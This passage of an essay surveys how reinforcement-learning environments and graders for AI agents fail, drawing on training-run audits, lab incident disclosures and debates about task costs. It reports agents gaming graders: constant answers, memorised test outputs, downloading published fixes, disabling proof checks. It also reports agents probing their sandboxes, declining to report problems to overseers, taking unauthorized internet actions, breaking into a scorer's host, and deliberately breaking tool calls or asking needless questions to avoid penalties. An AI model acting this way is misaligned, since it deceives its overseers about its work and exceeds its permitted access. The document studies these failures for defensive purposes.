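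$$f(L)_i \le f(L)_{i+1} \quad \text{for every neighbouring pair of items in } f(L)$$

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, and a proof that it does would be valid. The specification should also require the result to contain the same items as the input. Ana's original grader had the same gap, and proving that a program never leaves a repeated email address would not have closed it.

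*The Specification Spectrum* describes a problem it calls specification inversion. Proving a program correct moves the work from checking the program to writing the requirement, and a complete formal requirement for an ordinary business application is often longer and harder to write than the program. The essay therefore recommends formal verification for selected parts of a system. Projects that use the proof assistant Lean typically have tens of thousands of lines of code, and the largest, Lean's own compiler, has 150,000 to 200,000.

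A verified part also depends on unverified software around it, such as databases and the code that reads files. Graders have the same weakness. One of the two Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks that Rajan hacked required a Lean proof. The mathematics of the proof checker was sound, but the task's author had let the agent control how the checker ran. The submission could therefore switch off part of the checking, and the grader accepted an invalid proof.

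Formal methods can also find faulty tasks. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes software that translates a task's specification and its tests into formal statements and tries to certify that the task is broken before any agent attempts it. If the translation is faithful, a proven mismatch between the instruction and the tests means that at least one of them has to change, whatever the developer intended. This method cannot reveal a mistake that both contain. For example, if the instruction and the tests both treat two customer entries for John Smith as different people, there is no mismatch to find, and only somebody who knows the customers can tell whether that is right.

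## What developers report from full training runs

Checks before training find the faults that a person or an attacking model looks for. In a full training run, the model makes many thousands of attempts and learns to repeat whatever scores well. Several developers have published what they found when they read those attempts.

The most detailed account comes from General Reasoning, which runs a platform for training environments. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model for 200 steps in 147 environments. In most attempts, a lead agent hires up to eight specialists, and they all share files, a message board and a single reward. The team audited the environments before training but still merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during the run.

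### What the Avalon-M1 audits found

The team audited 10,000 to 100,000 attempts every one to three days. Programs checked for impossible results (such as two final scores for one attempt), crashes, signs of known shortcuts in the agents' commands, and large groups of attempts with identical scores. For the three best attempts in each environment, the team reconstructed the graded work and checked what it actually did.

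The table shows the main kinds of fault. An environment can appear in several rows.

| Fault | What happened | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference | Feedback, error messages or metadata contained answers, rubrics or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Lost attempts | Server stalls or memory limits ended the attempt | 49 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | The reference was wrong, or no solution could pass | 34 |
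| Conflicts between agents | Several agents used the same file or grader at once | 24 |
| Misfiring safeguards | The environment blocked honest work or hid its results | 23 |
| Constant answers | One answer, repeated everywhere, earned much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | Work that the agent should have written itself called existing software | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The agent could find the solution in the environment or online | 14 |
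| Failures of LLM judges | The judge gave no verdict, or took too long | 11 |

The most common fault was that the environment revealed the answer, often in a message meant to help the agent try again. In Ana's task, this would happen if the calendar responded to a wrong booking with "expected Wednesday, 14:00".

Many other faults were breakdowns, some of which the environment scored as 0. Zarov and colleagues point out that these false zeros depend partly on what the agent did, so they bias training as well as adding noise. For example, if only long test runs exhaust the memory, the model learns to test less.

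The number of fixes doesn't show how much of the reward was undeserved, since a single fault may affect anywhere from one attempt to thousands. The average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training, but the team didn't train a second model on the unrepaired environments, so it's unclear how much the repairs contributed.

### Scores for doing nothing useful

One task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, or 75% of the best honest result, because too many test cases expected an error. Of 225 attempts, 53 ended with exactly that score.

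In another environment, the task was to write a program that tells valid cryptographic data from invalid data. The grader multiplied the share of valid items that the program accepted by the share of invalid items that it rejected, so that a program giving the same answer every time would score 0. A program that guessed at random still got a quarter of the points. In a simulation, random guessing scored about 12,200 points, compared with 1,500 for a legitimate but incomplete reference program.

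For such tasks, Zarov and colleagues recommend Youden's index, the quantity $J$ from the theory of random grading errors. Here it measures the agent's program instead of the grader:

$$J = \text{share of valid items accepted} + \text{share of invalid items rejected} - 1$$

| Program | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Product | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
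| Right on 80% of each kind | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The team also recommends testing each grader with trivial programs, such as ones that always pass, always fail or return nothing, and checking that they score close to zero. This extends the check that an untouched starting state must fail, and a developer can do it without a language model.

### Shortcuts that moved

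When developers closed one shortcut, agents often found another. In OpenSWE, a public set of coding tasks, agents could find the published fix in the project's stored history. After the team removed that history, one audit found that agents downloaded the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Some tasks need the internet to install software, so the team wrote rules for which addresses each environment may reach instead of blocking all access.

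The same thing happened in an environment where agents write a compiler. The team had expected some agents to store the right outputs for the public test programs, so the grader also ran slightly altered copies of those programs. One agent's stored table matched all 518 altered copies and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Deeper alterations made the table fail on 98.6% of the programs. Zarov and colleagues conclude that developers should check the property they want instead of blocking each trick as it appears. Here, that means generating new test programs for every submission.

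A model can also have learned the answers to a task during pretraining, and no change to the sandbox would remove that knowledge. In a cricket-betting environment built on past matches, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market. The difference is consistent with the model having learned the match results in pretraining.

The team also saw behaviour that no grader covered. In 25 environments, agents probed the software that ran them, for example by trying to stop its processes, though the team found no agent that obtained login credentials. In separate safety tests, the model almost always refused harmful actions throughout training. But in two of three scenarios it became less likely to report problems to human overseers, and stayed that way. Zarov and colleagues suspect the cause is that no task rewarded such reports, but they haven't tested this.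 Another possible cause is learned cheating, which led to wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiment.

### Faults in public task sets

General Reasoning built most of the environments itself and took the others from public collections. Nearly all the public ones needed repairs:

- SWE-rebench V2 named the hidden tests in its feedback.
- SWE-Gym left the original fix in the project's history.
- R2E-Gym included tasks with empty instructions.
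- TMax-15K lacked the reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed.
- The coding tasks that Xiaomi released with its MiMo-V2.6 models still contained the solution in 519 of 2,698 cases.

The audits of SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym described earlier checked whether the tests accept the right patches. Leaks are a separate fault, so the results of training on these collections also depend on how carefully each team cleaned them. General Reasoning plans to release repaired versions, so it has an interest in showing that the originals are faulty, but the data are public and others can check its claims.

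### Screening and monitoring at Xiaomi

Xiaomi's own account, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), covers two models, with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 in total. Reinforcement learning cost $0.9 million for the smaller model and $2.6 million for the larger one. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost.

Before training, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each coding task four times. A second agent read the attempts alongside the instruction, tests and reference patch, worked out what a correct solution requires, and flagged attempts whose score disagreed with its judgement. Xiaomi also ran each task's tests eight times with a reference patch to find unstable results. Another agent then searched the prepared environments for leaks, much as in adversarial repair. It found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen in earlier training,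 and Xiaomi kept cleaning the environments until the agent found no more.

Early versions of Xiaomi's model tended to look up published fixes, so Xiaomi also collected these cases, had the model correct its reasoning in them, and added the corrected examples to an earlier stage of training. A low rate of cheating afterwards can therefore result from this training as well as from the quality of the environments.

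During training, Xiaomi audited recorded attempts at regular intervals. On most coding tasks, a language model that could inspect the code and run tests also compared all 16 attempts in a group. If it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, that attempt's score became 0, and the training software recalculated the group's advantages.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), IQuest Research's report on a 320-billion-parameter model, describes similar layers of protection, with two differences. The software blocks forbidden requests while the agent works and notifies the agent, so the attempt can continue honestly. IQuest also excludes confirmed cheating from training instead of scoring it 0.

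The table shows the effect of each choice on a hypothetical group of 16 attempts. Six are honest successes, eight are failures and two copied a leaked fix, and the detector catches one of those two. The table uses Xiaomi's basic advantage, which is the score minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation. For exclusion, it applies the same formula to the 15 attempts left after the caught one is removed.

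| Treatment | Honest success | Caught copy | Missed copy | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Caught copy scores 0 | +0.56 | −0.44 | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| Caught copy excluded | +0.53 | 0 | +0.53 | −0.47 |

Giving detected copying a score of 0 discourages it, while excluding it neither discourages nor encourages it. Either way, a copy that the detector misses gets a larger advantage than it would without a detector. Over many steps, this could favour the kinds of cheating that the detector doesn't recognise.

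### What a share below 2% could miss

*MiMo-V2.6* reports that the logged share of confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. If this is a share of all attempts, there could be up to about 500 cases per step. But neither the passage that gives the percentage nor the caption of its chart defines the denominator. The passage links the percentage to the online grader's correction, while the caption refers to attempts with detected reward hacking.

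Cheating rates are higher when measured over rewarded attempts than over all attempts, because cheating is more common among successful attempts. In the early Maco-RL run, Zhang and colleagues found that agents had used leftover reference code in 12.3% of all attempts at feature tasks, compared with the 42.8% of rewarded attempts mentioned earlier. At the same ratio, 2% of all attempts would be about 7% of the rewarded ones.

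The online grader looks only for reliance on a leaked or outside answer, so it doesn't flag an honest but wrong patch that passes weak tests. It compares attempts at a coding task only when some succeed and others fail. If all 16 attempts use the same leak and pass, the grader doesn't examine them, though the model would learn nothing from that group under a pass-or-fail score anyway. When the grader's output is unusable, training uses the original advantages.

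Even within this scope, the logged share depends on how many cases the detectors catch. A logged 2% means a true share of 4% if they catch half the cases, and 10% if they catch a fifth. A developer could measure the fraction caught by planting known shortcuts. Xiaomi built both the environments and the detectors, so a kind of leak that its staff hadn't thought of could be present in the environments and go undetected.

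An outside check by Zarov and colleagues found leaks in 19% of the released coding tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Xiaomi's account of removing all later history from every task and searching until no exploit remained. The released tasks may differ from those used in training, or the search may have missed this leak. The finding doesn't directly contradict the 2% figure, because an agent doesn't use every solution it could find.

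Xiaomi compared training with and without the online grader in a smaller experiment on coding tasks. With the grader, the pass rate kept improving through step 52, while without it, attempts grew much longer and the gains were hard to sustain. Separate audits found that models trained without the grader increasingly hid errors, loosened validation and changed settings to suit the tests. The grader also rewards better-written solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from catching cheating.

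### Separating the agent's failures from the grader's

Several teams now try to identify the cause of a low score before training on it. *IQuest-Q1* outlines a design in which the model learns only from failures it caused. The training software ignores failures of the environment or harness and discards the attempt entirely if the grader is at fault. Zhang and colleagues likewise leave out attempts that failed because of the infrastructure when they calculate the group's average and when they update the model. Both approaches avoid the false zeros that Agent World Model gives for server errors.

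During Maco-RL's first stage, the judge for office tasks penalised invalid tool calls too lightly, which contributed to repeated reward collapses. The team then added stricter checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt that made a malformed call, giving it a score of 0. Training was stable from step 170 to step 270. Because the team made these changes together, their separate effects are unknown.

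### What closed laboratories disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI say much less about the environments they train on. Both disclosed pauses in training in the summer of 2026, but only after incidents that involved outside organisations and would have been hard to keep private. Outsiders can't see a faulty grader in a private training run, so the lack of reports about faulty graders is weak evidence that the graders are sound.

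Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. All these models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards.

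Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to the trade publication OODA Loop, most of this training has resumed, but some environments are still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic told the news site Axios that it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). This stated reason has more to do with containing and monitoring the model than with correcting what the graders reward.

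In a later assessment, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. It also acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a misconfigured security task that has no permitted solution. These statements confirm that flawed environments remain a problem at a leading developer, but they can't be compared with the counts from Avalon-M1.

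Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. OpenAI now requires its strictest security safeguards for all work on its Astra models, and many training and evaluation jobs remain paused until they meet that standard. The company had already focused its monitoring on large reinforcement learning runs and internal use of its newest models, which it considered the highest risks.

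In July 2026, before OpenAI's pause, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked. Because this didn't happen in training, it is evidence of what the agents already tended to do rather than of what a training run was rewarding at the time.

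## Interviews, prices and the dispute over what limits training

In January 2026, Barber and Denain published the fullest public account of how leading developers obtain their training material. It draws on what 18 people who make or buy that material told them, nine in calls and nine in writing.

### What the interviewees reported

Quality control was the main complaint. One founder said finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another said their company could earn more if it could produce more tasks of the required quality. A researcher at an AI developer complained that many suppliers have a language model write cloned websites without proper testing, and that a large share of these clones are too buggy to be useful.

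Interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important property of a task. One founder said that a grader needs many rounds of revision before it is robust. Interviewees remained concerned even though models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year.

The interviews show that these problems trouble buyers as well as sellers, but not how common the problems are. Barber and Denain quote people anonymously, give no count for most statements and don't say how they chose whom to ask. Even a random sample of 18 people would have about a 15% chance ($0.9^{18}$) of missing an opinion held by a tenth of the industry. Sellers also have a commercial reason to describe good tasks as scarce. Prices are more reliable when a seller and a buyer give the same range, as they did for single tasks.

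### What tasks and environments cost

Two other sources add to the interviewees' prices. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a price for simple website copies. Inc. Russia, citing a Business Insider article, reports what the start-up Micro1 pays for a company's internal messages and documents, some of which it turns into simulated workplaces.

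| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees, including a seller and a researcher at a younger AI developer |
| One especially complex software task | $20,000, rarely | Interviewees |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Elaborate copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Interviewees |
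| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |
| Internal data of one mid-sized company | $100,000 to $2 million | Micro1, through Inc. Russia |

These figures can overstate what an environment costs per task. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500. Kourabi and Patel report that developers buy such websites once and reuse them for later models. They believe OpenAI has bought hundreds.

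Total spending on environments is large but well below spending on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. For comparison, they give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

### The case for expensive tasks

Mechanize, a company that builds software engineering tasks for AI developers, argues that developers should pay more per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the cost of training on a task. They assume attempts of 500,000 tokens, a price of $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task:

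$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 15 \times 64 = 480 \text{ dollars}$$

If a developer uses the task in five research and production runs, the compute costs $2,400. A developer who pays $100 for a poor task might waste far more than that on training with it. Erdil and colleagues therefore expect spending on tasks to rise in proportion to spending on compute.

The price per token is what customers paid for output from xAI's model Grok 4 in August 2025. Using it as a cost makes sense if the developer could otherwise have sold the same computing capacity. Without that demand, the cost is closer to what the developer pays for chips and electricity. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that customer prices can be about three times the cost of compute, which would reduce the $2,400 to $800.

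The other assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 16 attempts per question, which would lower the cost per run to $120. On the other hand, a commenter on Greenblatt's post points out that attempts at hard software tasks often run to millions of tokens. Xiaomi's spending suggests that $480 is too high for an ordinary run. Its entire reinforcement learning run for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model cost $2.6 million, which would have paid for fewer than four training steps at $480 per task.

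Whether an expensive task is worth buying also depends on how much better it is. Suppose 60% of tasks priced at $100 are usable for training, compared with 90% of tasks priced at $1,000. The cost per usable task is the price plus the compute cost, divided by the usable share.

| Compute per task | $100 task | $1,000 task |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $4,167 | $3,778 |
| $800 | $1,500 | $2,000 |

With these invented shares, the expensive task is the better buy only if compute costs more than $1,700. Correcting for the customer price alone would therefore reverse the conclusion. The comparison also assumes that the developer spends the full amount on bad tasks, but some faults show up after a few attempts, so the developer can drop those tasks early. Careful construction has its clearest advantage in preventing wrong work from passing, because that fault is harder to notice.

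Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from generated tasks and low-paid contractors. Five months later, interviewees gave prices of up to $2,000 per task. Greenblatt had expected average spending to be perhaps a tenth of the forecast or less, so the interviewees' range lies between the two predictions. The $2,400 figure in Barber and Denain's article comes from Mechanize, so it does not independently support the forecast.

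The deadline passed in August 2026, and there seems to be no public price per task from after January. Company revenues provide only indirect evidence. In *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, Shao (2026) reports in Fortune that Halluminate, which builds finance environments, claims annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures. If that means $50 million and each task cost $2,000, the company would be selling 25,000 tasks a year. Nine employees could hardly oversee that many handmade tasks, even with a network of outside experts, so Halluminate probably charges more per task, generates much of its material automatically or also sells other things.

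### The case for generating tasks in bulk

Chae and colleagues rebuilt websites for under four dollars each, while a supplier charges $20,000 for a simple copy, about 5,000 times as much. At that price, a developer can afford to discard most of what a model generates. The argument for bulk generation is that programs can then check what is left, while cheaper and better models keep reducing the cost of both generating and checking.

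The collection SWE-rebench shows how much automatic filters may discard. As Kourabi and Patel describe it, the process begins with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public repositories. It keeps merged changes that have tests and an adequate description of the problem. A language model works out how to install each project so that a program can run the tests. Only 21,336 tasks remain, less than 5% of the original number of proposed changes.

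Generation can also produce tasks that no repository history contains. SWE-smith inserts bugs by asking a model for subtle errors, altering the code with fixed rules, reversing old changes or combining several small bugs. Each bug must make at least one existing test fail. Kourabi and Patel infer from published work that leading developers probably combine both methods. They report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

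Code is the most favourable case because tests already exist and a program can run them. Even there, the audits found that some accepted patches were wrong. For office work, a model usually has to generate the data, the answer and the grader together, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. Kourabi and Patel see promise in rubrics written by models but report that AI developers still mostly buy rubrics written by people.

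In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt writes that models do especially well on large software projects when they can write their own tests and keep improving the program until it passes. He is unsure whether building environments is this kind of work, since it isn't easy to verify that an environment is reasonable. But he also finds it unclear how much harm a fairly large share of flawed environments would do. If the harm is small, as in Zhang's experiment with weak tests, generating environments cheaply becomes much more attractive.

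Suppliers can combine human and generated work. Halluminate had deal professionals write and review a benchmark of 88 tasks based on anonymised company acquisitions. The best of seven models averaged 51% on it. In one task, the agent revises a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, some of which replace earlier instructions. Professionals can judge which instruction should count, and software can then produce variations. Halluminate's chief executive says the complexity of its environments has to double every six to eight months for them to remain useful. If this seller's estimate is right, developers will get fewer than five uses out of many tasks.

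### Patel: skill by skill

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, treats the existence of this industry as evidence about the models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that if models will soon learn on the job, it is pointless for developers to train them in advance on every piece of office software. If they won't, he argues, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge work, is not close.

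People do not practise using every program they might need. Patel describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told the biologist that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel replies that she is valuable because she does not need a new training procedure for each such judgement, even though laboratories prepare slides differently and her work changes from day to day.

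He also argues that developers' purchases reveal what they expect. Some people hope that AI will soon automate AI research, and that the automated researchers will then work out how models can learn from experience. Patel suggests that if developers were confident in this plan, they would not now put so much effort into skills an automated AI researcher doesn't need, such as making a consultant's slides.

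One reply is that a developer can teach a skill once and share it among all copies of a model, which is more efficient than having each copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he objects that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to a company or a person. For example, no training environment could teach Ana's assistant that Chloe likes to leave early on Thursdays. The assistant has to learn this from Chloe or Ana and remember it.

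The purchases are weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because even a model that generalises well may need practice to become reliable. A task that costs $2,000 can pay for itself if it slightly improves a product with many users, and developers need revenue whatever they believe about automated research. Developers could also automate a great deal of work even if models generalise poorly, by repeatedly finding valuable skills that models lack, building tasks to teach those skills and adding them to the next training run.

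The training experiments fit parts of both positions, because gains carried over to unfamiliar software but were usually largest on tasks similar to the training tasks. Greenblatt's own observations partly support Patel. He finds that models' judgement improves more slowly than their other agent skills, and he doubts that it carries over well between fields.

Patel expected developers to release an early form of on-the-job learning in 2026, but thought that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes a more optimistic prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that the problem "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

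### Greenblatt: no sudden jump

Some people expect better environments to produce a sudden leap in progress, because they think developers have so far scaled up reinforcement learning with poor ones. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), agrees that quality matters but expects improvements to help sustain the existing trend.

Greenblatt argues that a steady trend already consists of many separate improvements. Better environments probably contributed to the progress of late 2024 and 2025, and progress would have slowed without further improvements of this kind. A developer that now puts more effort into environments takes it away from other work that was probably almost as useful. He counts perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale and large-scale pretraining of models that generate text.

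He gives a similar answer to the idea that models will soon build their own environments. They will help people build them before they can do it alone, so the benefit should arrive gradually. He also estimates that eliminating mistakes in developers' largest training runs would bring forward only about half a year of progress, even if it were worth as much as four times the computing power.

Greenblatt still expects developers to spend heavily on environments. A budget of $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. But he expects this spending to be about a tenth of what developers spend on compute for reinforcement learning. Developers can quickly buy more chips from an established industry, while hiring and supervising many more task writers takes longer. The interviewees' complaints about quality control support him on this point.

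By April 2026, progress had been faster than he expected, and he raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. His reasons included stronger models, very large software projects that models had completed, and an expected increase in training compute. He did not attribute the change to a sudden improvement in environments. The faster progress doesn't show that he was wrong about environments. Outsiders can't isolate the effect of environments because developers don't publish how the quality of their training material has changed.

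### Training on real use

Developers could avoid building some environments by training a model on the work it does for its users. Cursor does this with Composer, the coding model in its code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

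A simulated coding environment can reproduce the user's computer well, but simulating the user is much harder. The simulation may also differ from real use in ways that people don't notice. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect a fake environment and behaves differently there than in production.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. With the trained version, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the starting rates or margins of error. The results suggest a modest improvement, but an edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed the mistake.

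Two faults in the reward taught the model to avoid difficult work:

- **Broken tool calls.** Cursor at first excluded attempts with invalid tool calls from training. The model learned to make such calls deliberately on tasks where it would probably fail, since an excluded attempt could not earn a negative reward. Cursor now counts these calls as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits. The model began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it could not be penalised for code that it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

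The second fault is awkward to fix because asking a question is often the right response. Penalizing every question would teach the model to guess.

An invented example shows why training can favour avoiding hard requests. Suppose the average score across all users' requests is 0.7, and the model would succeed at one hard request 20% of the time. If training compares each score with that average, an honest attempt has an expected advantage of 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. An attempt excluded because of a broken call has an advantage of 0, so training favours the broken call. GRPO would instead compare the attempt with others at the same request, but each request in production usually happens only once.

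Feng (2026) illustrates this difficulty with a customer-support conversation in the conference talk *Learning on the job*. The record shows how the customer reacted to one answer, but not how they would have reacted to another. The developer can't restore the starting state and try a different answer. The data may also come from an older version of the model, which makes it harder to use for updating the current one.

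Feng gives two examples from other training runs in which failures changed what a model learned. In one run, about 10% of tool calls failed because of network problems, and the model's responses became steadily shorter although the grader did not penalise length. If one failed call is enough to lose the reward, an attempt with five calls avoids failure 59% of the time, and an attempt with 20 calls only 12%. In another run, attempts that ran out of time were excluded from training. On hard problems, the model could avoid a score of zero by making many slow calls in quick succession until it reached the time limit.

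These cases limit the advice to exclude attempts that fail because of the environment. Exclusion works when the failure is unrelated to the agent's actions, as when a server stops responding at random. If the agent can cause the failure, exclusion gives it a way to avoid bad scores. A developer therefore has to find out what caused a failure before deciding whether to exclude the attempt.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide because they notice when their work isn't done. This depends on whose reactions the developer measures. Suppose Ana's assistant earns a reward if the budget meeting stays on her calendar and she doesn't complain. If it makes room by deleting Chloe's doctor's appointment, Ana may be satisfied even though Chloe misses it. With real users, the developer no longer has to write Ana's request or build her calendar, but still has to decide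 which reactions count as success, and mistakes now affect real people.

Feng says that a single deployed model that learns from all its interactions is a goal nobody has yet demonstrated. Much of the work still requires people to read records, describe what should improve and select examples. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand agents that work as consultants will probably discover more than the next thousand.

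### What each view predicts

| View | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive handmade tasks | The average price per task rises with compute to several thousand dollars | Leading developers continue to pay a few hundred dollars, or generate most of their tasks |
| Bulk generation | The cost of a usable task falls without making the trained model worse | Handmade tasks produce better models for the same total spending |
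| Patel | New products and jobs continue to need their own tasks until models can learn at work | Models learn a new company's work from ordinary use, with little extra training |
| Greenblatt | Better environments contribute to steady progress | A developer improves its environments and gets a large jump without a similar increase in compute |
| Training on real use | Users' reactions teach skills that simulated environments miss | Rewards rise while independent reviewers find no improvement in the work |

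A developer could compare the first two views directly by training two copies of one model, one on handmade tasks and the other on generated ones, with the same total budget for tasks and compute. The developer would then test both copies on tasks from neither source. The result would probably differ between coding, where tests are easy to run, and office work, where they are not.

Patel's prediction needs to be tested over a longer period. A developer could record how many new tasks a model needs to reach a fixed success rate in each unfamiliar application. If that number falls as the model learns more applications, training it on individual skills is also teaching it to learn new ones. If the number stays the same, the total cost of writing specifications will grow with each new kind of work.
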